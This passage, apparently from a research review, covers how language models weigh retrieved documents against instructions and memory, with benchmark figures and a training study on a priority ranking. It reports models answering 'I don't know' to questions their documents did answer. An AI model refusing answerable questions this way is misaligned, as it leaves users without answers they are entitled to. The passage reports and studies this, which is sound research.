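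No model answered more than half the questions correctly under all nine combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes scored close to zero. This measure is very strict. A model that was right 90% of the time in each combination, independently of the others, would be right in all nine on only 39% of questions.

When documents contradicted memory, Qwen2.5 models did up to about 20 points better under the context-exclusive instruction, which restricts a model to its documents, than under the other two. Llama models did up to 10.2 points worse. The instruction also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 12.1 points when the documents were good. In a sample of the Qwen models' new errors, at least 84% were "I don't know" responses to questions that the documents did answer. An operator who chooses this instruction to make answers checkable should expect some unnecessary refusals.

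GPT-5.2 also failed to follow such instructions reliably in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues trained models to follow a fixed ranking, with instructions above documents and documents above memory. They added about 7,400 synthetic examples to a general instruction dataset. In some examples, the question contains a false assumption that the model must accept even though the documents contradict it. Others pair true documents with a question that the base models answered wrongly from memory, so the model needs the documents to answer correctly.

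They tested Mistral-7B on questions with such assumptions, scoring the overlap between its answers and the expected ones. The model scored 28.4 out of 100 after general instruction tuning alone and 89.4 with the added examples, slightly above GPT-4o's 86.5. It also got better at using documents to correct its memory. When given a document, it corrected 61.2% of the biomedical answers it had gotten wrong without one, up from 41.5%.

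In principle this ranking could satisfy both sides of the disagreement, because an instruction to distrust the documents would outrank the documents. Zhou and colleagues did not test that kind of instruction. The instructions in their data add facts or assumptions to the question, whereas the operator of a web search system would need to tell the model something about the documents, such as that they may be unreliable. Without such an instruction, a model that follows the ranking would answer from a false web page even when its memory is correct.
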